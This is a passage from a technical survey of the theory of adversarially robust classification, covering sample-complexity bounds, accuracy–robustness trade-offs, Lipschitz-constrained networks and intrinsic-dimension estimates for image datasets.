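up to smaller factors that depend on r. Without an attacker, the same formula applies with the original distance. The attack therefore increases the data requirement by reducing r. If it lowers r from 6 to 4, reaching the same excess error takes roughly e^2.5, or 12, times as many examples, whatever the dimension.

Two problems with the same original distance can differ in difficulty under attack. In an example from Dan and colleagues, the noise has variance 1, the class averages are θ and −θ, and ρ is 6/√d. In the first problem, θ is 6 in one coordinate and zero in the rest. In the second, it is 6/√d in every coordinate. Ordinary classification is equally easy in both. Under attack, the first problem stays easy in high dimensions, while the second becomes impossible because the attacker can erase every difference between the classes.

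Their rate describes large samples, so it does not replace the √d result. Their method inverts an estimated covariance matrix, which requires at least about d examples, while Schmidt and colleagues' comparison concerns samples much smaller than d. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) extend the analysis of optimal robust classifiers to three classes and to classes of unequal size. They find that the conflict between ordinary and robust accuracy grows as the classes become less balanced.

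### Results for general classes of functions

When no specific distribution is assumed, learning theorists usually measure the complexity of a class of classifiers by its VC dimension v, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Ordinary learning takes a number of examples roughly proportional to v. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that robust learning is also possible whenever v is finite. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) explains that the number of examples sufficient for their result depends on both v and the dual VC dimension, which exchanges the roles of points and classifiers. The dual dimension can be exponential in v, so the sufficient number of examples can be exponential in v as well.

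Montasser and colleagues' method may have to return a classifier outside the original class. For some classes, every method that returns a member of the class has poor robust accuracy, even though ordinary learning succeeds. Adversarial training is such a method, since it picks one network from a fixed architecture. But this theorem concerns specially constructed classes, so it does not show that adversarial training fails for neural networks.

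Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs of d bits, of which an attacker can flip ρ. Under their stricter definition of robustness, the classifier must give each perturbed input its own correct label. The rules to be learned are monotone conjunctions, such as "bits 1, 5 and 7 are all 1". Ordinary learning takes on the order of d examples. Under the uniform distribution, robust learning takes at least 2^(κρ) examples for any fixed κ below 2, once d is large enough.

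The proof uses two rules with no bits in common, each requiring 2ρ bits to be 1. With ρ = 10, about one random input in a million satisfies each rule. A sample of 131,072 inputs contains no positive example of either rule with probability 0.78, so the learner usually cannot tell which rule is correct. This hardly affects ordinary accuracy, because always answering "no" is right on almost every input. But at least half of random inputs have ten or more of a rule's twenty bits set to 1, and the attacker can set the rest. The two rules give different answers on those inputs after the attack, so a classifier cannot be robust for both.

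The number of examples grows exponentially with the attacker's budget ρ, not with the number of bits d. If ρ is at most log₂ d, the lower bound is only a power of d. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of examples is then enough for a broader family of rules, called k-decision lists, if neighbouring inputs have similar probabilities. But for k = 2 and the uniform distribution, their bound on the polynomial's degree in the inverse of the target error is on the order of 16,000, and they ask whether it can be improved.

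Robust learning under this definition requires some condition on the distribution. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), proves that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the attacker can flip only one bit. This is because the training data may never include the inputs on which two candidate rules disagree, even though those inputs are one flip away. Montasser and colleagues' positive result is compatible with this because it requires a perturbed input to keep the original input's label.

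Gourdeau also considers learners that can ask questions. Asking for the labels of inputs near the training examples does not remove the exponential data requirement for conjunctions. A learner does better if it can ask whether its current classifier is correct throughout a neighbourhood and receive a counterexample if it is not. Some classes can then be learned robustly under any distribution, as long as the neighbourhood is as large as the attacker's budget.

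### Using unlabelled data

A robust classifier has to give the right label and keep it when the input changes slightly. Only the first of these requires labelled data. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, turn this observation into the bound

robust error ≤ ordinary error + probability that some perturbation changes the prediction.

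The bound holds because an attack can succeed only if the original prediction was wrong or the perturbation changed it. A learner can use unlabelled inputs to estimate how often perturbations change its predictions. The bound does not reduce the total amount of data needed, since the learner still needs enough inputs to make its predictions stable on new ones.

Zhai and colleagues prove that in the Gaussian model, one labelled example and on the order of d unlabelled ones are enough for a robust error of at most 1%, for ρ up to ½ and large enough d. Their method finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most. The inputs have variance d + σ² along θ and σ² in every direction perpendicular to θ, so the direction found is close to θ or −θ. The labelled example then determines which.

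Three other groups worked on the same idea independently in 2019. Two of them, Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues, used self-training. They trained a classifier on the labelled data, used it to label the unlabelled data, and then did robust training on both. Zhai and colleagues report that both groups proved guarantees in the Gaussian model and improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Uesato and colleagues took their extra images from Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. Carmon and colleagues also improved certified robustness.

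Self-training works in the Gaussian model because the classifier from one labelled example is right about 99% of the time. Multiplying each input by its predicted label and averaging the results therefore gives about 0.98θ, plus noise and a very small bias. In the CIFAR-sized example, the learner needs only slightly more self-labelled inputs than it would need correctly labelled ones. The number in Zhai and colleagues' theorem is much larger, on the order of d, but the theorem shows only that this many are enough.

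In experiments, Zhai and colleagues treated part of MNIST and CIFAR-10 as unlabelled, and using those images improved robust accuracy. Self-training is harder on real images than in the Gaussian model, because the first classifier's mistakes may be concentrated on particular kinds of image, and averaging does not remove such mistakes. Later work on adversarial training has used extra and generated images on a much larger scale.

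### When more data harms ordinary accuracy

More data can also widen the gap in test loss between a robustly trained model and an ordinary one when there is no attacker. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) compares these losses for linear classifiers on unperturbed Gaussian data. The classifiers minimise the linear loss −y(w·x), with every weight between −W and W. Suppose each coordinate has mean μ for positive examples and noise σ.

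For ρ below μ, the gap between the two losses grows while

n < max{ 3/2, 2 ln(1/(1 − ρ/μ)) } · (σ/μ)²,

and eventually shrinks to zero. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, it grows up to 18 examples. With ρ = 0.99, it grows up to 36. For ρ above μ, the gap grows at every n.

These results follow from how robust training sets a single weight. If m is the average of yx in that coordinate over the training set, training chooses the weight w between −W and W that maximises wm − ρ|w|. When |m| exceeds ρ, the weight is W or −W, matching the sign of m. Otherwise it is zero. In a small sample, m is often above ρ by chance, so the robust classifier resembles the ordinary one. As the sample grows, m approaches μ. If μ is below ρ, the attacker can cancel the coordinate, and its weight goes to zero. If μ is below ρ in every coordinate, robust classification is impossible with any amount of data.

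The limiting gap is thus Wμ per coordinate. Chen and colleagues give 2Wμ, which would require a weight of −W, but a weight of zero does better on the robust training objective. With the correct weight, the gap is half as large as they report at every n, so their conclusions about when it grows and shrinks still hold.

The correction matters more for Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, who study the robust classifier's own loss on unperturbed data in the same model. They state three cases:

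- For small ρ, more data always reduces the loss.
- For ρ slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again. In this case they also assume that μ/σ is the same in every coordinate.
- For ρ of at least μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example.

The middle case disappears if the weight is zero whenever |m| < ρ. The loss then depends on the probability that m is above ρ minus the probability that it is below −ρ. When μ > ρ, adding examples raises the first probability and lowers the second, so the loss always falls. Only the case ρ ≥ μ supports the claim that more data can hurt.

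Min and colleagues also consider a two-dimensional problem that counts errors instead of using the linear loss. Positive and negative points lie opposite each other, each at a distance μ from a line between them, and the boundary can be any step function. Without data, a slight preference for flat boundaries selects the line itself, which makes no errors. Robust training then pushes the boundary to a distance ρ from each training point. If ρ is more than 2μ, the boundary passes the opposite point and misclassifies it, so ordinary accuracy falls as examples accumulate. They call this model highly simplified. They also observed losses rising with more data in simulations of support vector machines and linear regression.

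Both papers say Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound is of order d, but the theorem gives √d / log d. The cases in which more data hurts don't contradict the theorem, because they concern loss on unperturbed inputs, while the theorem bounds the number of examples needed for low robust error.

### Robust error without a limit on L

The results in this section place no limit on L, and a model with a very large L can still have low robust error. For example, the rounding classifier for black-and-white inputs has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps wherever a change in a rounded coordinate flips the decision. It is still robust after training on one example, because no inputs lie near the jumps, even after an attack.

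In the Gaussian model, by contrast, a small L is not enough for robustness. Dividing w by its length gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of 1, however many examples the learner has used. In the CIFAR-sized example with ρ = ¼, the score from one training example averages about 11.2 on positive inputs, and the attacker can lower it by about 11.1. With five training examples, the average rises to about 23.3, but the attacker can still lower the score by only about 11.1. The extra data improves robustness by widening the margin, without changing L.

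A Lipschitz certificate can verify this improvement. Changing every coordinate by ¼ moves the input a Euclidean distance of 13.9, so the certificate covers every positive input with a score above 13.9. With five examples, about 97% of positive inputs score above that.

These numbers are also compatible with More and colleagues' finding that robust and ordinary loss have similar bounds within a Lipschitz class, because those bounds are too coarse to show that one example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues make the same point about margin-based bounds, which in their model would require a growing number of examples even for ordinary accuracy. The gap they prove exists only because ordinary learning in their model needs far fewer examples than such bounds suggest.

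## Does a small Lipschitz constant cost accuracy?

Networks trained to resist attack usually make more mistakes on unperturbed inputs. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), ordinary training reached 93.8% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training reached 83.5%. Some researchers think this loss can be unavoidable, while Yang and colleagues blame current training methods. Requiring a small Lipschitz constant L is different from requiring robustness at a given radius, and either requirement can lower accuracy when the other does not.

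### A distribution on which robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1. The first coordinate of the input equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small. As in the problem with two Gaussian clouds, these weak coordinates are reliable only in combination. With η = 3/√d, the sign of their average equals y 99.87% of the time.

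An attacker who can change every coordinate by 2η can move the mean of the weak coordinates from ηy to −ηy, which makes them look exactly like those of the other class. The attacker can't flip the first coordinate, because that takes a change of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ then has

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p).

For p = 0.95, an ordinary accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%.

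The proof compares how often the first coordinate conflicts with the weak ones before and after the attack. Before the attack, they point to different classes on 5% of inputs. A classifier with 99% accuracy must follow the weak coordinates on at least four-fifths of those inputs, since errors on the other fifth already add up to 1%. After the attack, the conflict occurs on 95% of inputs, and the weak coordinates point to the wrong class. The classifier is therefore right on at most a fifth of these, which is 19% of all inputs. On the remaining 5%, every coordinate points to the wrong class, and the classifier would have to make many more ordinary errors for each of these inputs it got right.

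More data does not help, because the best ordinary classifier and the best robust classifier are different functions. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has 95% accuracy with or without the attacker. The theorem assumes that this coordinate is imperfect and that the radius ρ is at least 2η. With 3,072 weak coordinates, 2η is about 0.11, small compared with the noise in each coordinate.

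A small L does not reduce accuracy on this distribution. Adding up the weak coordinates and dividing by √d gives a score with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 1 and an accuracy of 99.87%. This score is certifiably correct on 97.7% of inputs for perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1. The attack in the theorem has length 2η√d, or 6, which is the distance between the two class averages in the weak coordinates. The accuracy loss in the theorem therefore comes from requiring robustness to a perturbation that large.

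*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that such perturbations do not produce proper adversarial examples under its definition. Under the data distribution, the weak coordinates of a typical attacked input favour the wrong class by about 66 million to one, while the first coordinate favours the original class by only 19 to one. If such an input occurred naturally, it would therefore almost certainly have the opposite label. Whether a classifier should keep the original label depends on what the labels mean. For photographs, people usually judge that a tiny change to the pixels leaves the subject unchanged.

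### Bounds from overlapping classes

Accuracy is also limited when the same input can belong to more than one class. The lowest error any classifier can achieve, called the Bayes error, is then above zero. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog.

They argue that robustness increases this error. A classifier that is robust at an input correctly classifies every point within ρ of it, including a point chosen at random from that neighbourhood. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed its accuracy on randomly perturbed inputs, which is at most one minus the Bayes error of the perturbed data. Random perturbation spreads out each class's distribution (a convolution), so classes that were separate may start to overlap.

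Suppose class A is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, class B is uniform from 1.2 to 2.2, and inputs can be perturbed by up to ρ = 0.3. The classes don't overlap, so ordinary error can be zero. Random perturbations make them overlap between 0.9 and 1.3, which gives a Bayes error of 3.3%. The minimum robust error is 20%, because an attacker chooses the worst perturbation. With the boundary at 1.1, for instance, the attacker can push every A above 0.8 and every B below 1.4 across it. If the gap between the classes were at least 2ρ = 0.6, the minimum robust error would be zero. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), the full bound includes a second term for inputs with uncertain labels, where robustness forces a prediction to agree with its neighbours.

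Zhang and Sun calculate that certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%. They compare this with the best published results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. The bound would explain why progress was slow, but it depends on an estimate of how the classes are distributed between the available images. Ordinary networks classify about 94% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so natural ambiguity can account for only about 6 of the 32.5 points that the bound rules out. The other 26 must come from overlap that the perturbations create, but the actual CIFAR-10 images show no sign of so much overlap.

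### How far apart the classes are in image datasets

Yang and colleagues searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of images with different labels. They measured distance by the largest difference in any pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, contains images from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Usual ρ | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair between test and training sets | Half the training distance, divided by ρ |
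|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

A ratio above 1 means that an attacker who can change each image by at most ρ cannot turn two images with different labels into the same image. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, namely two copies of one picture with different labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet contained three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. These cases show that real classes do overlap, but rarely.

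If every two classes are at least 2r apart, an accurate and robust classifier can be built from distances. Let the score for class i be

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r,

and choose the class with the lowest score. At an input from class i, the score for i is 0 and every other score is at least 2. Moving the input by r changes each score by at most 1, so in the worst case the two scores meet at 1. The classifier is therefore correct everywhere closer than r to the data. Yang and colleagues state the Lipschitz bound of 1/r near the data, but a distance never changes faster than its input, so the bound also holds globally. For the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106 and 1/r is about 9.4.

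These constants use the largest pixel difference, while most Lipschitz networks use Euclidean distance. Two images that differ by 0.212 in some pixel are at least 0.212 apart in Euclidean distance, which guarantees an r of only 0.106. That is smaller than 36/255 (about 0.141), the radius most often used for certified accuracy. Images usually differ in many pixels, so their Euclidean separation is probably much larger, but these measurements don't establish that.

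Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is not intrinsic to image classification. They note that the distribution constructed by Tsipras and colleagues is not separated, because Gaussian values are unbounded. However, a finite sample from that distribution would pass their separation test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with 3,072 weak coordinates each, two examples nearly always differ greatly in at least one coordinate. The closest pair with different labels is typically about 3.8 apart, 35 times the attack radius of 0.11. Some function therefore fits the entire sample robustly, but no classifier with 99% accuracy on new examples can have a robust accuracy above 19%.

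Separation therefore shows that a smooth function can fit the dataset, but not that such a function can predict new images well. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, but they still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets because images close to another class seem too rare to appear there. Human vision also suggests that robust recognition is possible, although Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks. Part of the models' advantage may come from fragile patterns that people ignore.

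Results on MNIST are evidence that a smoother network need not be less accurate. Yang and colleagues tested TRADES, a training method that penalises changes in the prediction within the attack radius. With the larger of their two networks, TRADES reached 99.59% accuracy, compared with 99.51% for ordinary training. Steepness around test images fell from 23.1 to 1.4. Shrinking the scale of the network's scores could also lower steepness, but accuracy under attack rose too, from 86.0% to 98.7%.

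### What a network with constant 1 can represent

Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant sets the constant to 1 without changing the network's decisions. Béthune and colleagues also construct a function with constant 1 from any decision boundary, provided each region includes its own edge. Its value is the distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. No function with constant 1 and the same decisions gives larger certificates, since each certified distance equals the true distance to the boundary. To show that networks can learn such functions, they trained one to reproduce the distance to a nearly fractal curve, a Koch snowflake with four rounds of subdivision.

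A particular architecture may still be unable to represent the function. Networks usually enforce a Lipschitz constant of 1 by limiting every layer to a constant of 1, which can rule out functions that a ReLU network could otherwise compute. For example, |x| has constant 1 and equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the two weight matrices in this formula each have a spectral norm of √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 halves the output to |x|/2.

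Béthune and colleagues cite a result of Anil, Lucas and Grosse that ReLU networks that preserve the length of gradients compute exactly the linear functions with an offset, so they cannot compute |x|. A network with the GroupSort activation, which sorts values in pairs, can compute |x| in steps that each have Lipschitz constant 1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort orders them as −|x|/√2 and |x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2 to give |x|.

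### How the scale of the loss changes accuracy

A network that can represent an accurate function may still fail to learn it if the loss favours another one. Suppose 10% of examples are at x = 0 with label −1, and the others are split equally between x = −1 and x = 1, with label +1. We want the function with constant 1 that minimises the cross-entropy loss

log(1 + exp(−τ · y · f(x))),

where τ is a fixed factor that multiplies the score. Whatever the value at 0, the loss is lowest if f rises as steeply as allowed on both sides, so the best function has the form |x| + a. Only the offset a remains to be chosen, by minimising

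0.9 · log(1 + exp(−τ(1 + a))) + 0.1 · log(1 + exp(τa)).

With τ = 1, the minimum is at a = 1.34. The score is positive everywhere, so the classifier misclassifies every example at 0 and its accuracy is 90%. With τ = 10, the minimum is at a = −0.39. The score is −0.39 at 0 and 0.61 at the other two points, so accuracy is 100%. Accuracy changes from 90% to 100% at τ = ln 17, or about 2.83. The data, the set of available functions and L = 1 are the same in both cases.

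The examples at −1 and 1 have a certified distance of 2.34 with τ = 1 and 0.61 with τ = 10. At a radius of 0.7, misclassifying the examples at 0 is the right choice, because examples with different labels are only 1 apart and no classifier can be robust on both. At a radius of 0.3, misclassifying them lowers accuracy by 10% unnecessarily.

Béthune and colleagues prove that a very small τ favours the function with the largest average certified distance, where mistakes count as negative. That function can be wrong on nearly half of the inputs even if the classes don't overlap. A large τ favours accuracy. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with constant 1 at several values of τ, without modifying or adding images:

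| τ | Accuracy, 1,000 training images | Accuracy, 50,000 training images | Certified at 36/255, 50,000 images | Certified at 108/255, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33.8% | 40.6% | 37.0% | 29.7% |
| 1 | 38.5% | 51.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| 2 | 38.6% | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| 8 | 37.8% | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% |

On the full dataset, raising τ from 0.25 to 8 increases accuracy by 22 points but removes nearly all certified accuracy at the larger radius. With only 1,000 images, the same change increases accuracy by 4 points. Another experiment used a different architecture, random changes to the training images and a tuned loss, and a small network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% accuracy. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute part of these networks' poor reputation to the default setting of τ = 1.

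### Learning guarantees

With L fixed, the training error becomes a better guide to the test error as the number of examples grows. Béthune and colleagues prove that if neither L nor network size is limited, then for any training set, some network fits it almost perfectly but has an arbitrarily high test loss. They acknowledge that this example no longer applies if the architecture stays fixed while the dataset grows.

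They also consider classifiers that answer only when the score is at least m in absolute value. Two points with opposite answers must then be at least 2m apart, which limits the VC dimension of the class. For inputs in the unit ball, they prove that the VC dimension is at most (3/m)ᵈ for any architecture, so a larger network cannot weaken the guarantee.

The upper limit still grows exponentially with the dimension d. With m = ¼ and d = 10, it is 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion. Béthune and colleagues also give a lower limit of (1/m)ᵈ, but the required spacing of 2m justifies only (1/(2m))ᵈ, which is 1,024 here. The true value could be far below 62 billion, but for any fixed m below ½ it grows exponentially with d, as does the number of examples needed to learn an arbitrary Lipschitz function. These guarantees do not explain why networks with Lipschitz constant 1 learn from 50,000 photographs.

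### Choosing the constant during training

*LiST* describes a way to set L automatically. The method holds back a tenth of the training data and, after each pass through the rest, finds the temperature T that would best calibrate the network. It then divides L by T, which lowers L if the network is overconfident (T above 1) and raises it if the network is underconfident. Once L settles, the method fixes it and continues training with all the data. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.7, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another.

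The table compares this with networks trained at fixed constants. The loss subtracts the offset from the correct class's score, which forces the network to learn wider margins.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| *LiST*, no offset | 86.6% | 34.5% |
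| *LiST*, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Ordinary network | 93.0% | none |

The network with L = 1 is worse than the one with L = 4 on both measures, so reducing L does not always improve robustness. The results also don't show that a small L limits accuracy, because raising L has the same effect on the loss as raising τ. The experiment therefore varies the quantity that changed the outcome in the one-dimensional example.

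Calibration selects a reasonable compromise, but not the most robust one. When the number of training images fell from 50,000 to 10,000, the chosen L fell from 34.7 to 15.7. Accuracy dropped from 86.9% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, probably because the lower L made the network more robust. Certified accuracy was 34.5% in the main comparison, which appears to use the same setting as the 25.8% result, so small differences in certified accuracy between these experiments may not mean much. On CIFAR-100, the chosen L was 25.0, which gave 57.3% accuracy and 10.4% certified accuracy.

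### Three causes of lost accuracy

A network with a small L or low robust error can lose accuracy because no good smooth function exists, because the architecture cannot express one, or because the data do not identify it. A badly scaled loss can have the same effect as any of these, so an experiment to distinguish them should first try many values of τ. It should then measure robust accuracy on training and test images while varying the number of images and the size of the network.

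If the architecture is the cause, robust accuracy is low even on the training images and improves with a wider network or a different activation. Béthune and colleagues found that larger networks with Lipschitz constant 1 had both higher accuracy and larger certified distances on Fashion-MNIST. Architecture may also explain some of the difference in *LiST* between 88.6% at L = 128 and 93.0% for the ordinary network, since the constrained networks used different layers. Training on an artificial problem with a known distance function and unlimited examples, like the snowflake, would isolate the effect of architecture.

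With too little data, robust accuracy is high on training images and low on test images, and the gap closes as the dataset grows. The CIFAR-10 results of Yang and colleagues fit the first part of this pattern. After adversarial training, the network withstood their attack on 93.5% of training images but only 43.5% of test images, so the architecture could fit the training images robustly. Part of the gap came from the training procedure. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, to TRADES raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and narrowed the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, without new images. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, at about 84.5%.

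A gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy at one sample size does not prove that more data would help. A network could also memorise a sample from the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, with high robust accuracy on the training examples and low robust accuracy on new ones. As the sample grew, the gap would close, but robust test accuracy would never exceed 95%, whatever the architecture. To find out whether image datasets have such a limit, researchers would have to add images until training and test accuracy agree, then check that a larger network doesn't raise both. If robust accuracy still levelled off below ordinary accuracy, they could show people the perturbed images that the network gets wrong. If people also changed their answers, the classes would overlap at that radius. If they kept the original labels, a better robust classifier would exist,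 and the cause would be the model or its training.

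## Which dimension and scale belong in the bounds for real data?

The exponential bounds depend almost entirely on the dimension and on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread of the data. Most of the calculations above used the number of input coordinates as the dimension. For photographs, this may overstate the number of examples needed by hundreds of orders of magnitude.

Let D be the diameter of the data, the largest distance between two inputs, and let s be the class separation. As explained earlier, fitting labels of +1 and −1 to classes separated by s requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 2/s. Changing the units of the input multiplies s and D by the same factor, so how hard the problem is can depend on s and D only through the ratio s/D.

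The packing argument gives the dependence. A d-dimensional ball of diameter D has room for at least (D/2s)ᵈ points with spacing s. If coin tosses decide their labels, the no-free-lunch argument gives every method an expected classification error of at least 25% unless

n ≥ ½ · (D/2s)ᵈ.

Each added dimension multiplies this threshold by 5 when s is a tenth of the diameter, but by only 1.25 when s is four-tenths. When s is half the diameter, the bound becomes trivial.

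### Doubling dimension

*Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) replaces the number of coordinates with the doubling dimension k, which depends only on distances. Any ball in the data can be covered by some number of balls of half its radius, and k is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number needed. Two half-length intervals cover an interval, so a straight line has k = 1, even if it runs through a space with 3,072 coordinates. The definition also works for strings of text compared by edit distance, which have no coordinates.

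Repeated halving shows that at most (2D/s)ᵏ points with spacing s fit in the data. This limits how many points an L-Lipschitz function can label arbitrarily with a given margin. Gottlieb and colleagues use this limit to prove that if such a function fits every training example with a margin of 1, its test error falls roughly like 1/n once n passes a threshold of order (LD)ᵏ, which is exponential in k. Past that threshold, doubling the data roughly halves the error bound in any dimension. In the classical analysis of nearest-neighbour classification, the excess error falls only like n^(−1/(k+1)).

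The explicit bound has large constants. It contains (16LD)ᵏ, which is about 10⁷⁶ when k = 40 and s/D = 0.4. The lower threshold for a 40-dimensional ball with the same ratio is 3,762 examples.

Their method can also ignore some training examples to lower L, although the guarantee then improves only as 1/√n. Because s enters the threshold with exponent k, if k is 40 and discarding a few mislabelled images doubles s, the threshold falls by a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

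Real data may lie near a low-dimensional set without lying exactly on it. *Adaptive Metric Dimensionality Reduction* (2013) bounds the Rademacher complexity of Lipschitz functions for this case. The bound depends on the lower dimension and on how much the distances must be distorted to reach it, but not on the original dimension.

### Estimates from nearest neighbours

If data fill k dimensions evenly, doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵏ. In high dimensions, the distances to successive neighbours are therefore nearly equal. Levina and Bickel's estimator uses this fact. If Tⱼ is the distance from a point to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate from m neighbours is

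k ≈ 1 / (average of ln(Tₘ/Tⱼ) over j = 1, …, m − 1).

For example, three neighbours at distances 9.0, 9.5 and 10.0 give an estimate of 12.8.

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) applied a version of this estimator to standard image datasets. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension varied with the number of neighbours used, which ranged from 3 to 20. They found 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates.

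They also tested whether this dimension affects learning. They made pictures of two dog breeds with a generative network, which turns a list of random numbers into an image, and varied how many of the numbers were free to change. Classifiers needed more examples to reach a given test error as this count rose from 16 to 128. Resizing the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across had little effect. Real datasets with higher estimated dimensions were mostly harder to learn, with some exceptions when there were few examples.

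These experiments support using intrinsic dimension in place of the number of pixels, but they do not confirm exponential growth. If the number of examples needed grew as 2ᵏ, where k is the intrinsic dimension, it would rise by a factor of 65,536 between 16 and 32 dimensions, far more than such an experiment could measure. The experiments also measured ordinary error, without an attacker.

### Why the estimates may be too low

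The estimator can underestimate high dimensions. Using 10,000 of the same generated images, all of one breed, and 20 neighbours, Pope and colleagues estimated a dimension of 11.8 for 8 free numbers, 27.9 for 32, 31.9 for 64 and 31.3 for 128. The number of free numbers is only an upper limit on the dimension, so the true dimensions could be lower than 8, 32, 64 and 128. But when they added 256-dimensional random noise to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a dimension of at least 256, the five-neighbour estimate rose only from 21 to 27.6.

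Too few samples can cause this bias. For 10,000 points spread evenly through a 100-dimensional ball, the nearest neighbour of the centre is typically about 91% of the way to the edge. The estimator assumes that a point's neighbours come from a small region of even density, but no such region contains enough points.

Other estimators give widely different results. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues obtained dimensions of 7, 11 and 96 from three alternatives. They preferred their own method because the others did worse on generated images with at most ten dimensions, but that test doesn't show how their method performs at a hundred dimensions.

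In *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) instead estimate the dimension with a diffusion model, a trained image generator. The model learns which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable. Very close to the data manifold, the surface on which the data lie, that direction is almost perpendicular to the surface. They add slight noise to one image many times, collect the directions and count the independent ones. The dimension is the number of pixels minus this count.

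On artificial images with 100 dimensions, this method gave estimates of 98 and 100, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 34 to 40. On MNIST, it gave estimates from 66 for the digit 1 up to 152 for the digit 9, while the nearest-neighbour method gave 13 or 14. As a check, Stanczuk and colleagues trained networks to compress the digit images into a list of numbers and reconstruct the images from it. Reconstruction was still improving quickly at 14 numbers and levelled off near 152.

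That check concerns reproducing every detail of an image, and a classifier may need far fewer. The two methods also measure the data at different scales, so a dataset can look 14-dimensional at the distance between neighbouring images and 150-dimensional at much smaller distances. The relevant scale for packing bounds is the class separation.

A newer nearest-neighbour estimator does not settle which dimension to use for real data. In *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) prove that their estimator approaches the true dimension on any smooth surface, as long as the density is bounded above and away from zero. Levina and Bickel's estimator has a similar guarantee, which holds only as the sample grows without limit. For finite samples, Ong and colleagues calibrate their formula on Gaussian data, using dimensions from 10 to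 40 for most real datasets. A dataset with a true dimension of 150 would be well above that range.

These estimates describe images, and pairing the images with captions cannot lower the dimension. A network's internal representation may have fewer dimensions than its inputs, and Pope and colleagues cite work in which the dimension fell in the later layers. But an attacker changes the inputs, and a small change to an input can produce a large change in the representation.

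### Curvature and scale in the law of robustness

The law of robustness can also use intrinsic dimension. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* requires the data to lie on a surface whose Ricci curvature, a measure of how strongly it bends inwards, is at least of the order of its dimension everywhere. A sphere of radius 1 meets this condition, but nobody has shown that photographs lie on such a surface. If the data satisfy only a weaker condition, a Poincaré inequality, Bubeck and Sellke say they could prove that L is at least of order n√d/p. Keeping L near 1 would then take about n√d parameters instead of nd.

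Scale also matters, because an L-Lipschitz function varies less on a smaller sphere. In the law, a d-dimensional sphere of radius r is equivalent to a sphere of radius 1 with dimension d/r², so a 40-dimensional cluster of radius 0.1 counts as 4,000-dimensional.

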